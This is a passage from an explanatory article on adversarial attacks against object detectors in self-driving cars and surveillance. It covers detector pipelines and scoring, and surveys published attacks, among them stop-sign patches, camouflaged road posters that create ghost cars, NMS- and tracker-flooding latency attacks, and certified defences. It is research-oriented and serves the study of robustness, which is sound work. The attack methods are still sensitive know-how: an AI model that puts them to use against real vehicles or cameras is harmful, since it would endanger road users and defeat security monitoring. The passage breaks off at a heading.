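# Adversarial robustness when perception systems must see many objects: self-driving cars and surveillance

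## How machines detect many objects, and what an attack on them is

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding every object of interest in an image and giving each one a position and a label. Self-driving cars use it to locate the pedestrians, vehicles and signs around them, and surveillance systems use it to find people and follow them from frame to frame. An object detector is a model that takes an image, or the cloud of distance points that a laser scanner records, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Its adversarial robustness is how accurate that list stays when somebody deliberately changes the input to cause errors. Researchers first studied such changes on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector on a busy street may have to return twenty boxes, and a single manipulated sign can make several of them wrong.

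### From one image to a path

Suppose the front camera of a car, the ego vehicle, photographs a junction with four pedestrians, two other cars and a stop sign. The detector has to find these seven objects without being given their number. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains that detectors therefore predict far more boxes than there are objects and then discard most of them.

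The classic design has two stages. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) slides a small network across a grid of typically about 2,400 positions and evaluates nine reference boxes at each, in three sizes and three shapes. This produces about 21,600 candidate boxes, or proposals, per image. Each gets an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any class. About 300 proposals go on to the second stage, which picks a class for each and adjusts its edges. One-stage detectors, the best known being the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and class scores across the whole image in a single pass. In both designs, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), the raw output is a large set of predictions that still needs filtering. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes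 a current one-stage model whose dense version produces 8,400 candidates per image.

The filtering usually takes two steps. First, a confidence threshold deletes every box whose score falls below a set value. Then non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, since one pedestrian in clear view may still have a dozen boxes around her. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes this as a greedy procedure that keeps the highest-scoring box, sets to zero the score of any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best box left until none remain.

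This rule is crude and can remove correct detections even without an attack. Two of the four pedestrians, walking arm in arm, may have boxes that overlap as much as duplicates do, and one of them is then deleted. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes fixed thresholds in 3D detectors for ignoring crowding and occlusion and often suppressing valid detections. YOLO26 can run without non-maximum suppression because Jocher and colleagues trained a second branch to give one box per object, with at most 300 per image, though the version that uses suppression is typically still a little more accurate.

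Few cars rely on one camera. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares the sensor sets of the main manufacturers. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, four lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and six radars (which measure distance and speed by radio), while Tesla uses eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar. Sensor fusion combines the data from the sensors. Early fusion merges the raw data, mid fusion merges the features that networks compute from each sensor's data, and late fusion produces a separate list of objects for each sensor and then reconciles the lists.

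A tracker then links the boxes across successive frames, giving each pedestrian a consistent identity, a speed and a direction. Sensors, detectors, fusion and trackers together make up the perception stack. The planner uses the resulting list of objects to choose the car's path and speed. In a modular system like this, the planner works only from the list, so if a person is missing from it, the planner chooses a path as if that person were not on the road. A surveillance system has the same perception stages but sends its tracks to an operator, an alarm or an archive.

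### How researchers score a detector

To count a detector's errors, we need a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true box. Usually the prediction counts as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the prediction is correct. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33 and the prediction is an error, although it still covers half of the true box.

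Now say that the detector returns six boxes for the junction, all of them well placed:

| Reported class | Confidence | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.95 | Car |
| Pedestrian | 0.90 | Pedestrian |
| Car | 0.88 | Car |
| Stop sign | 0.81 | Stop sign |
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | Figure on an advertising poster |
| Pedestrian | 0.60 | Pedestrian |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here five of six, or 83%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here five of seven, or 71%, because two pedestrians have no box. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.75 removes the false box on the poster but also a correct box on a pedestrian, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 57%.

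Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision values at each correct box, taken in order of confidence, divided by the number of real objects. For the pedestrians, the precision is 1 at the first box and 2/3 at the third, and the two pedestrians without a box add 0, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. The cars and the stop sign score 1 each. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the classes, which is 0.81 here even though the detector missed half of the pedestrians. Benchmarks pool all their images before calculating average precision, and many smooth the precision-recall curve.

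The score also depends on settings that have nothing to do with how good the model is. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) measured the mAP of one YOLOv3 detector, with no attack, at 55.4% when the confidence threshold was 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5, the default for real-time use. An attack that lowers mAP by fifteen points therefore changes the score about as much as raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5, so the experimenters' choice of threshold matters a good deal.

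### What counts as an attack

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make a loss L as small as possible, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the problem as:

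maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ in Δ

Here x is the image, y is the true answer, δ is the change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the same form. The limit on Δ is called the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, because painting the whole image black defeats any detector. In a targeted attack, the objective also rewards one particular wrong answer, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

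The most common budget limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. No value may change by more than ε, say 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, but all of them may change at once. A budget on the total change instead lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. The total is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with a million pixel values, changing every value by 2 steps gives an L2 norm of 2,000, and so does changing just 100 values by 200 steps each. The first change is practically invisible, while the second shows up as scattered, glaring dots. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may print anything inside one region, such as a sticker or a poster, but may not change the rest of the scene.

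These norms may not match what a person would notice very well. Of the attacks that Winter and colleagues compared, OSFD made the smallest per-pixel change, 7 steps. Yet it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a distance designed to follow human judgements of similarity, while EBAD, with a budget of 10 steps, scored 0.11, so EBAD's images were closer to the originals by this measure. Winter and colleagues also found that ε means different things in different papers. In EBAD it caps the change in the finished image, while in another attack, CAA, it caps only the change at each iteration of the search.

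Attackers differ in what they know as well. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute in which direction to push each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most send in images and look at the answers. The usual way round this is transfer: build the attack on a model one does have, and hope that it works on the other. (Usage of "grey-box" is not settled. Winter and colleagues mean an attacker with partial knowledge, while *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses the word for attacks that carry over from a white-box model to others.)

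How much the knowledge helps an attacker depends on the pair of models. When Winter and colleagues built OSFD on YOLOv3, it cut YOLOv3's mAP by 91.3% and Faster R-CNN's by 90.7%, but it cut the mAP of DINO, a more recent transformer-based detector, by only 27.3%. When they built it on a version of Mask R-CNN whose feature-extracting network comes from the same family as DINO's, DINO's mAP fell by 40.2%. This is consistent with the idea that attacks transfer more easily between related models, though one comparison isn't enough to establish this.

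The first attacks were on classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear nature and gave a fast way of finding such changes. Attacks on detectors followed in 2017. In March, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, cut a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 72.07% to 3.36% with a change too faint to see. The same change in scrambled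 order left it at 71.97%, so the damage came from the pattern of the change and not its size. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on stop signs that another group had altered to fool a classifier. The detectors found them about as well as ordinary stop signs. The paper gave reasons why a physical object that fools a detector might not exist, but two months later three of its four researchers had made one.

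*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) tests three stop-sign patterns designed to fool a detector, both digitally and on a real sign. All three reliably fooled the detector when they were pasted digitally into video. When they were printed and stuck on a real sign, two worked only occasionally, and the third, by far the most extreme, did better. Distance, angle, light and the camera all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the model, so a physical attack needs a much larger change than a digital one.

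*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a test in which a drone filmed a Jeep with a printed patch, four feet square, on its roof. The researchers found no frames in which their patches worked as intended. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had already done far better at street level. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), they reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

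Digital attacks are easier to compute but require access to the data on its way from camera to model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one threat model in which the attacker intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it. An attacker can also interfere with the sensor signal without changing the file or the scene, for example by shining a laser into a lidar so that it registers points where there is nothing. Gupta and Passerone rank attacks by the skill they require, with a printed patch for a camera low on the scale, a calibrated laser for a lidar in the middle, and a radio transmitter that can imitate radar echoes somewhat higher.

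### Why a detector has more ways to fail

An attack on a classifier can only change the label, but an attack on a detector can make objects vanish, change their labels, add objects that aren't there, move boxes off their objects, or merely slow the model down. The detector's loss likewise has several parts, and an attacker can target any of them. Winter and colleagues list one for the class, one for the position of the box and one for objectness. Zhao and colleagues point out that hiding an object requires only pushing either its box confidence or its class probability below the threshold.

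A detector can be wrong in many more ways than a classifier. A classifier with 80 labels has 79 possible wrong answers for any picture. A detector with the same labels may give each of the seven objects at the junction the right label, one of 79 wrong ones, or no box at all. That makes 81 possibilities for each object and 81⁷, about 23 trillion, for the scene. Only one of them is correct, and the count leaves out misplaced boxes and boxes drawn where there is no object.

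In 2017, though, having many outputs seemed to protect detectors. Lu and colleagues argued in their October paper that a detector places its boxes imprecisely, so an adversarial pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled in ways the attacker can't foresee. Xie and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. Changing the image also changes which boxes the detector proposes, and the network may well label the new boxes correctly. They therefore attacked about 3,000 proposals per image instead of the usual 300 or so, so that almost any new box would lie close to one they had already attacked. For each proposal, they subtracted the score of a chosen wrong class from the score of the true class, then searched for the δ that minimized the sum of these differences over all the proposals. The sum would have only one term for a classifier, but for a detector it covers every object in the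 image, all attacked with the same δ.

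## Objects that vanish, change label or appear from nothing

Winter and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by how they change the output. There are five outcomes besides attacks that aim at any mixture of errors, and each affects the planner differently.

| Error | What the detector returns | Usual effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | No box for a real object | It treats the space as free |
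| Mislabelling | A well-placed box with the wrong class | It depends on the two classes |
| Fabrication | A box where there is no object | It brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Misplacement | A box of the right class, too far from the object | It may put the object in the wrong lane |
| Slowed inference | A list that arrives after the deadline | It works from an outdated list |

Detectors rarely place a box perfectly, so these definitions need a rule for when a box belongs to an object. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, supplies one, and Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, gives its thresholds. A box of the right class is misplaced if its IoU with the object is at least 0.1 but below 0.5. A box with the wrong class and an IoU of 0.5 or more is mislabelled. A box whose IoU with every real object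 is below 0.1 is a fabrication, and an object has vanished if the detector did not find it and no misplaced or mislabelled box accounts for that. (TIDE has two further categories, for duplicates and for boxes with both the wrong class and a poor position.)

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. In the earlier example, the box that was 20 pixels off its pedestrian counts as misplaced. If it were 35 pixels off, the IoU would drop to 0.07, and the same mistake would count as one vanished pedestrian and one fabricated pedestrian beside her. The type of error also doesn't show which part of the network failed. For example, *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traces TIDE's misplacement errors mainly to the part of the detector that assigns classes.

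### Misses and ghosts

Whether an error endangers anyone depends on how it changes the car's assessment of the whole situation. A safety-critical miss occurs when the perception stack makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it makes a safe situation look dangerous.

Vanishing usually leads to misses and fabrication to ghosts, but there are exceptions. If a pedestrian behind a shop window vanishes from the detections, safety is unaffected because the car was never going to hit her. A fabricated green light is a false detection that causes a miss, because the car may then drive into crossing traffic.

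Ghost objects are dangerous mainly when a car is moving fast with another vehicle behind it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the first brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. Both cars need 25 metres to stop once they start braking, but if the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car covers 30 metres before it starts to brake. If the gap was less than 30 metres, the second car hits the first.

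Even a small misplacement can cause either error. If a car is stopped 80 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, an ego vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second must immediately start braking at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time. If the detector places the stopped car 3.5 metres too far to the side, an error of about 4% of the distance, the car appears to be in the next lane and the planner does not brake for it. The opposite displacement makes a car in the next lane appear as a ghost in the ego vehicle's lane. If inference is slowed by half a second, the ego vehicle travels another 10 metres at this speed before it can respond.

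### When a wrong label matters

A wrong label is harmless if the planner would have chosen the same path and speed with the right one. But if the right label would have made the car slow down or keep a greater distance, the error amounts to a missed detection.

A car mislabelled as a truck usually passes this test, because the planner has to avoid both and still has the car's correct position and speed. The error changes little in ordinary traffic, though it might matter if the planner predicts that trucks will pull away slowly or turn wide.

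Labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian is worse if the planner uses the class to predict movement. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres in three seconds, while a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 15. A planner that predicts the shorter distance may turn the car across the cyclist's path. A tracker that has followed the cyclist for a while will have measured the true speed, which should prevent this. The error is therefore most dangerous when the cyclist has just come into view.

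A perception system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign has in effect missed the stop sign, and the car doesn't stop, even though the bounding box is correct and every road user has been detected. The opposite error, reading a speed limit sign as a stop sign, makes the system report a stop sign that isn't there.

The danger of labelling a person as a pole depends on where the person is standing. In the middle of the lane, the wrong label makes little difference because the car has to brake for a pole too. At the kerb, the planner may let the car pass a pole closely and at full speed because poles do not step into the road, so the wrong label may be as bad as no detection.

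In surveillance, the same error is nearly always a miss. An alarm that responds only to the class "person" ignores an intruder labelled "pole", wherever the intruder stands, so relabelling an intruder works as well as hiding one. Mislabelling can also make an object disappear from the detector's output. If an attack splits a car's score into 0.45 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck", neither reaches a threshold of 0.5, and the filter deletes the box.

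### Which error did the attack cause?

The usual score, mAP, is poor at distinguishing these cases. An attack from 2022 on the objectness score shows the difficulty. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked YOLOv4 by raising one part of its loss at a time, with a budget of 8 steps per pixel value. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, the detector's mAP was 80.10% without an attack. Raising the class loss cost it 9.59 points, raising the position loss cost 10.66, and raising the objectness loss cost 55.83. Raising all three together cost 55.48, so the other two added nothing. (The paper's claim that the objectness attack is 45.17% more effective refers to the gap in points between 55.83 and 10.66. As a ratio, the damage was about five times as large.)

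In Choi and Tian's example images, an attack on objectness produced many false boxes, though one might expect it to make objects vanish. This is probably because the objectness loss also covers empty candidate boxes, which far outnumber those on real objects. An attack can raise the loss by making the detector treat empty boxes as if they held objects. A fall of 56 points might therefore reflect missed objects, false boxes or both.

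Winter and colleagues therefore added two scores. The first, APloc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it measures only whether the detector finds objects, regardless of label. The second, the classification success ratio (CSR), is the share of real objects that have a well-placed box of the right class.

We can try the scores on the junction with four pedestrians, two cars and a stop sign, where the detector returned five correct boxes and a false one on a poster. Suppose that an attack either changes the labels of both cars, hides both cars, or adds two ghost cars with confidences of 0.93 and 0.85:

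| Effect of the attack | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Both cars become "trucks" | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Both cars vanish | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Two ghost cars appear | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Relabelling the cars lowers mAP exactly as much as hiding them, although hiding them could kill their occupants and relabelling them is nearly harmless. Only APloc distinguishes the two errors. By its formula, CSR falls when an object vanishes just as it does when one is mislabelled, so it depends on whether the detector finds the objects, although Winter and colleagues present it as independent of that. CSR therefore needs to be read together with APloc. Neither score measures how dangerous each error is.

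### Four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark compares four attacks. EBAD and CAA are designed to make a detector mislabel objects, Phantom Sponges to make it report objects that aren't there, and OSFD to cause any mixture of errors. OSFD, the newest, distorts the internal features the detector uses to determine both position and class, whereas Choi and Tian targeted the detector's losses. The seven target detectors are YOLOv3, YOLOX, FCOS, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, DETR and DINO, all trained on one collection of everyday photographs and tested on another.

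The table gives the relative fall in each score, in per cent, using the stronger setting for EBAD and CAA. The versions of EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges shown were built on YOLOv3, and CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

| Attack | APloc, YOLOv3 | CSR, YOLOv3 | mAP, YOLOv3 | mAP, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 19.5 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 4.5 |
| CAA | 52.1 | 67.8 | 92.1 | 3.8 |
| OSFD | 93.5 | 70.2 | 91.3 | 27.3 |
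| Phantom Sponges | 10.1 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 2.3 |

EBAD targets labels and worked as intended. YOLOv3 still found most of the objects, but CSR fell from 85.8% to about 42%. Someone who saw only the mAP would think that the detector had failed to find the objects. CAA also targets labels but lowers APloc more, which Winter and colleagues attribute to spurious boxes that appear when the attack alters the context of the image.

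OSFD left YOLOv3 with an APloc of 5.2% and a CSR of 25.6%, so the detector still had a correct box on about a quarter of the objects. APloc is so much lower that false boxes must have outranked the correct ones, by my arithmetic at roughly four to one or more. A planner that received these detections would have to deal with both missed objects and false ones.

The attacks also differ in how well they transfer. EBAD and CAA cut the mAP of YOLOX, which they were not built on, by only 12.1% and 10.6%. OSFD transferred far better to most targets. Three versions, each built on a different detector, were tested on the six targets other than DINO, and mAP fell by at least 70% in 17 of the 18 pairings and by 67.3% in the other. On DINO, the three versions cut mAP by 15.4% to 40.2%.

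Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of an image to the others. Their results support this only for DINO. DETR also predicts its boxes with a transformer, and OSFD cut its mAP by about 90%. The Mask R-CNN they tested extracts its features with a transformer, and it lost at least 77%. DINO differs from both in several ways, including a larger feature extractor and a higher score before any attack, and the benchmark doesn't show which of these differences protected it.

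The benchmark also tested DINO only against attacks built on other models. An attacker who has the model itself seems to do much better. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts the attention in a detector's encoder. It made detection collapse in DETR and DINO, including a DINO with the same type of feature extractor as in the benchmark, and versions built on one model also worked on the other. DINO's good result is therefore best read as resistance to the attacks used in the benchmark.

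The benchmark leaves out patches because their visible size isn't comparable with a faint change to the whole image. It also leaves out physical attacks, because light and camera angle are hard to standardise. It has no dedicated vanishing attack, since the researchers found no recent one with available code. This is a serious gap for driving, where vanishing attacks are the most direct way to make a detector miss an object.

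The nearest thing to evidence on vanishing comes from TOG, an older attack that Winter and colleagues tried and rejected. Its vanishing version cut mAP from 78.7% to 17.2% on the YOLOv3 implementation it was built on, but only from 75.8% to 66.9% on a different one. AFOG, a newer attack on DETR, was similarly fragile. It cut mAP to 13.2%, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6%.

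EBAD, CAA and OSFD compute a new change for every image, which took 17 to 84 seconds on the benchmark's hardware. A car's camera may deliver 30 images per second, so these attacks are too slow to run live on a moving car. An attacker on the road needs one pattern that works on many images, like that of Phantom Sponges, or an object placed in the scene.

### Ghost cars from a poster on the road

AdvRoad, an attack from November 2025, makes a camera-based 3D detector report a vehicle where there is none. It uses a flat poster, 2 by 4 metres, that lies on the road and looks much like the road surface. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker generally has to put something on a car to hide it, but needs no access to any vehicle to create a ghost.

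A generator network first learns to produce posters that the detector reports as a vehicle and that a second network, trained on more than 2,000 photographs of real road surfaces, accepts as road surface. Then, with the generator fixed, a search among its possible posters picks one that works well in a particular scene. The attack exploits the detector's reliance on surface patterns to infer a solid object, since a flat print can reproduce those patterns.

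Wang and colleagues tested this digitally on six detectors (three designs, each with two feature extractors), with 2,000 poster placements between 7 and 10 metres from the car. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Depending on the detector, 37.3% to 62.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with at most 1.5% without a poster. When the object had to be within half a metre, 8.2% to 28.8% succeeded.

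A plain photograph of a real car, laid on the road in the same way, worked almost as well as AdvRoad on one detector (45.1% of attempts against 49.1%) but far less well on another (6.3% against 44.5%). Some of these detectors can therefore be fooled without any optimisation, though a driver would notice the photograph. AdvPoster, an earlier and more garish poster from the same line of research, succeeded in 82.6% to 92.7% of attempts, which suggests how much effectiveness AdvRoad loses through its camouflage. The camouflage also makes AdvRoad harder to defend against. After the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on examples of each attack, AdvPoster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad's was still about 20%.

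For the physical test, the researchers printed a poster on banner fabric and trained a detector for their own camera. The detector reported a ghost in 49.4% of the images in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkling or partly covering the poster had little effect, and the attack still succeeded in 40.2% and 43.8% of cases, respectively. They didn't test rain or darkness, and suspect the poster would do poorly in both.

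These numbers probably overstate the risk to real cars. The digital tests counted every box with a confidence above 0.1, and a system with a higher threshold would discard some of the ghosts. Success was also measured on single images, while a tracker may dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. The attacker also needs to know the detector, because posters built for one model had success rates as low as 2.4% on another. Still, a ghost within 10 metres leaves almost no time to check whether it is real, and the safe response to a real car at that distance is to brake hard.

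### Correct lists that arrive too late

An attack that slows a perception system may leave every bounding box unchanged. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may not have time to act. A test that checks only accuracy would not detect the delay.

The classic target of attacks that slow a detector down is non-maximum suppression. In common versions of this step, the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. *Overload* (2023) describes an attack that floods the step with ghost candidates, more than 20,000 in most images. On a small onboard computer, the attack made two versions of YOLOv5 take on average 13 and 11 times as long as normal. The slower of the two went from about 16 milliseconds per image to roughly a fifth of a second.

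Later work has cast doubt on how much of this applies to deployed systems. EVADE, an independent study reviewed by Gu and colleagues, re-examined four such attacks on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. EVADE also estimated that, if suppression runs on a graphics processor, the attacks cannot produce enough candidates to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. That estimate comes from timing the suppression step on artificial candidates, not from measuring each attack on each platform.

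Newer detectors such as YOLO26 can run without suppression, so attackers can't target that step. The tracker still compares every box with every object it is already following. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked this comparison with a fixed pattern for each detector. The detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal. When the pattern could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, detection and tracking together, with a common tracker, took 1.18 times as long as normal for YOLO26 and 1.47 times for YOLOv10, and every frame met its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 steps, a much more visible change, YOLOv10 took 6.9 times as long and 62% of the frames were late. With two other trackers, every frame was late.

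The obvious remedy is to limit how many boxes the tracker accepts. A limit of five per frame reduced the slowdown for YOLO26 from 1.17 to 1.03, but it also discarded a third of the detections in scenes without an attack. An attacker who knows the limit could also try to give the ghosts higher confidence than the real objects. The tracker would then run on time but track ghosts instead of real cars and pedestrians.

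## Several errors from one cause: how joint failure differs from many single failures

All the scores described so far, from recall to CSR, count objects one at a time and pool the counts over a test set, so they don't show which errors happened together. In a joint failure, a single cause makes the detector miss or mislabel two or more relevant objects in one scene. The cause may be an attack, such as a patch on a wall, or something natural, such as low sun in the camera. If a detector misses one pedestrian because she is far away and another because a van half hides him, those are two single failures. One way to check for a joint failure is to remove the suspected cause and run the detector again. If a patch made the detector miss two pedestrians, the detector will find both once the patch is covered.

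### Equal recall, unequal danger

Suppose two detectors each process 100 scenes with ten objects per scene, and each misses 100 of the 1,000 objects, for a recall of 90%. Detector A misses one object in every scene, while detector B misses all ten objects in ten scenes and none in the other 90.

Whether B is more dangerous depends on how the objects relate to each other. Suppose two of the ten objects are pedestrians crossing side by side, and the car stops if it detects either of them. Detector A never misses both, so the car always stops, but detector B misses both in ten scenes, and the car drives at them.

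Now suppose the two pedestrians cross at different places, and the car has to detect each one to avoid hitting her. If A's misses are spread evenly across the ten objects, A misses one of the pedestrians in 20 scenes, while B misses both in ten. Both systems miss 20 pedestrians in total, but B's accidents are rarer and worse. Joint failure therefore adds the most danger where detecting one object can make up for missing another. This is common in traffic. For example, a car that has stopped for a pedestrian partly protects her from the traffic behind it, because the next driver will brake for the car even without seeing her.

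A formula shows what recall leaves out. If a detector misses each object with probability p, the chance that it misses two particular objects in the same scene is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two misses. Here p is 0.1 for both detectors. Independent errors (ρ = 0) would give a joint miss in 1% of scenes. Detector B has ρ = 1 and a joint miss in 10% of scenes, and detector A has a slightly negative ρ and none. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the figure to 3.7%, almost four times what independence predicts. For all ten objects the gap is enormous: independent errors would empty one scene in ten billion, and B empties one in ten.

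The two detectors also show why published success rates for attacks on several objects are hard to compare. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a method for finding adversarial patches, counts an attack as effective if the detector loses at least one of the objects it found before. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger later sets off an error. For the aim it calls global disappearance, an attack succeeds only if the detector finds none of the real objects in the image. Other papers report the share of all objects lost. If an attack had caused the misses of detectors A and B, the three criteria would give these success rates:

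| Criterion for success | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one object in the scene lost | 100% | 10% |
| Every object in the scene lost | 0% | 10% |
| Share of all objects lost | 10% | 10% |

### One image for all the objects

An attacker who wants several objects to fail has only one image to change. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, turn this into a formal definition, the collective threat model. It applies to any model that gives many answers about one input, such as a network that labels every pixel of an image. For a detector, we can let each answer stand for one real object. The attacker's problem is then:

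min over x′ in B of Σₙ 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ]

Here x′ is the changed image, B is the set of images within the perturbation budget, yₙ is the original answer for object n, and fₙ(x′) is the answer after the change. The bracket equals 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the targeted objects whose answers don't change.

The minimum is outside the sum, so the attacker must choose a single image x′ for all the objects. If the minimum were inside the sum, the attacker could use one image in which the first pedestrian vanishes and a different image in which the second does, but the camera delivers only one image.

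This matters for certificates, which are mathematical proofs that an answer can't change within a given budget. Suppose that each object n has its own certificate, a set Hₙ of changed images for which its answer provably stays the same. Schuchardt and colleagues then write:

min Σₙ 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ] ≥ min Σₙ 1[x′ in Hₙ] ≥ Σₙ min 1[x′ in Hₙ]

The left expression is the number of objects that actually survive the worst attack. The middle expression is the number that the certificates guarantee will survive when the attacker must use a single image. It can be lower because an object may survive a change that its certificate doesn't cover. The right expression is the number we get by certifying each object separately and counting the successes. It can be lower still because it lets the attacker use a different image for each object.

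In a small example, an attacker has a total budget of 1.0, and three objects lie in separate regions of the image. Breaking any one object takes 0.6 of the budget, applied in that object's region. The attacker can break any one of them, but breaking two would take 1.2, so at least two always survive. Certifying the objects separately gives a count of zero, because each can be broken on its own. If the certificates are cautious and guarantee each object only up to 0.45, they rule out the loss of all three objects (1.35) but not of two (0.9), so the collective count is one. The true number of survivors, the collective count and the separate count therefore satisfy 2 ≥ 1 ≥ 0.

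Separate certification is always safe, but it can be too pessimistic to be useful. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) presented the first collective certificate, which dates from 2021, and applied it to models that classify the nodes of a network. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the collective calculation raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. The paper also noted that the existing certificate for detecting several objects, from 2020, still treated each object independently.

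Proving that an attacker must divide the budget requires knowing which parts of the image each answer is sensitive to. An ordinary certificate gives only a radius. For example, it may guarantee that no change smaller than 0.6 will alter the answer for an object. If three objects each have that radius and the budget is 1.0, a single change of size 1.0 falls outside all three guarantees, so the collective count is again zero.

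The 2022 paper's method, localized randomized smoothing, provides the missing information. Ordinary randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability q when the noise has strength σ, no change with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(q) can overturn it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For q = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, this guaranteed radius is about 0.26. Stronger noise can give a larger radius but makes the image harder to read.

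The localized version uses different noise for different answers. For a pixel in the top right corner of the image, it adds little noise nearby and a lot far away, where the content hardly matters for that pixel. The certificate for answer n then holds as long as

Σ_d w_d · (x′_d − x_d)² < η

where d runs over the pixel values, the weight w_d is small wherever the noise was strong, and η measures the overall robustness of the answer. Each answer has its own weights and its own η. Given these, a linear program finds the attacker's best way to spread one budget over the image.

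Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on a network that labels the pixels of everyday photographs. Combining the localized certificates naively guaranteed nothing for perturbations with an L2 norm above 0.45, while the collective calculation raised that limit to 1.15. The method takes a lot of computation because it needed separate noisy images for each of 15 regions. Given the same total number of images, ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range, except for some of the most accurate models. The method also helps only if each answer depends mainly on one part of the image.

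Certificates give a lower limit on how many objects survive, while an attack gives an upper limit, since a better attack might break more. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) studies attacks on classifiers that can give one input several labels. It defines attackability as the largest number of labels that a single change within the budget can flip. Finding the worst set of labels is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and 20 labels already have more than a million possible subsets. Its method therefore builds the set greedily, adding at each step the label that seems likely to gain the most for the least extra change. A test that tries only a few combinations of targets may well miss the worst joint failure.

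### When the attacker doesn't have to share

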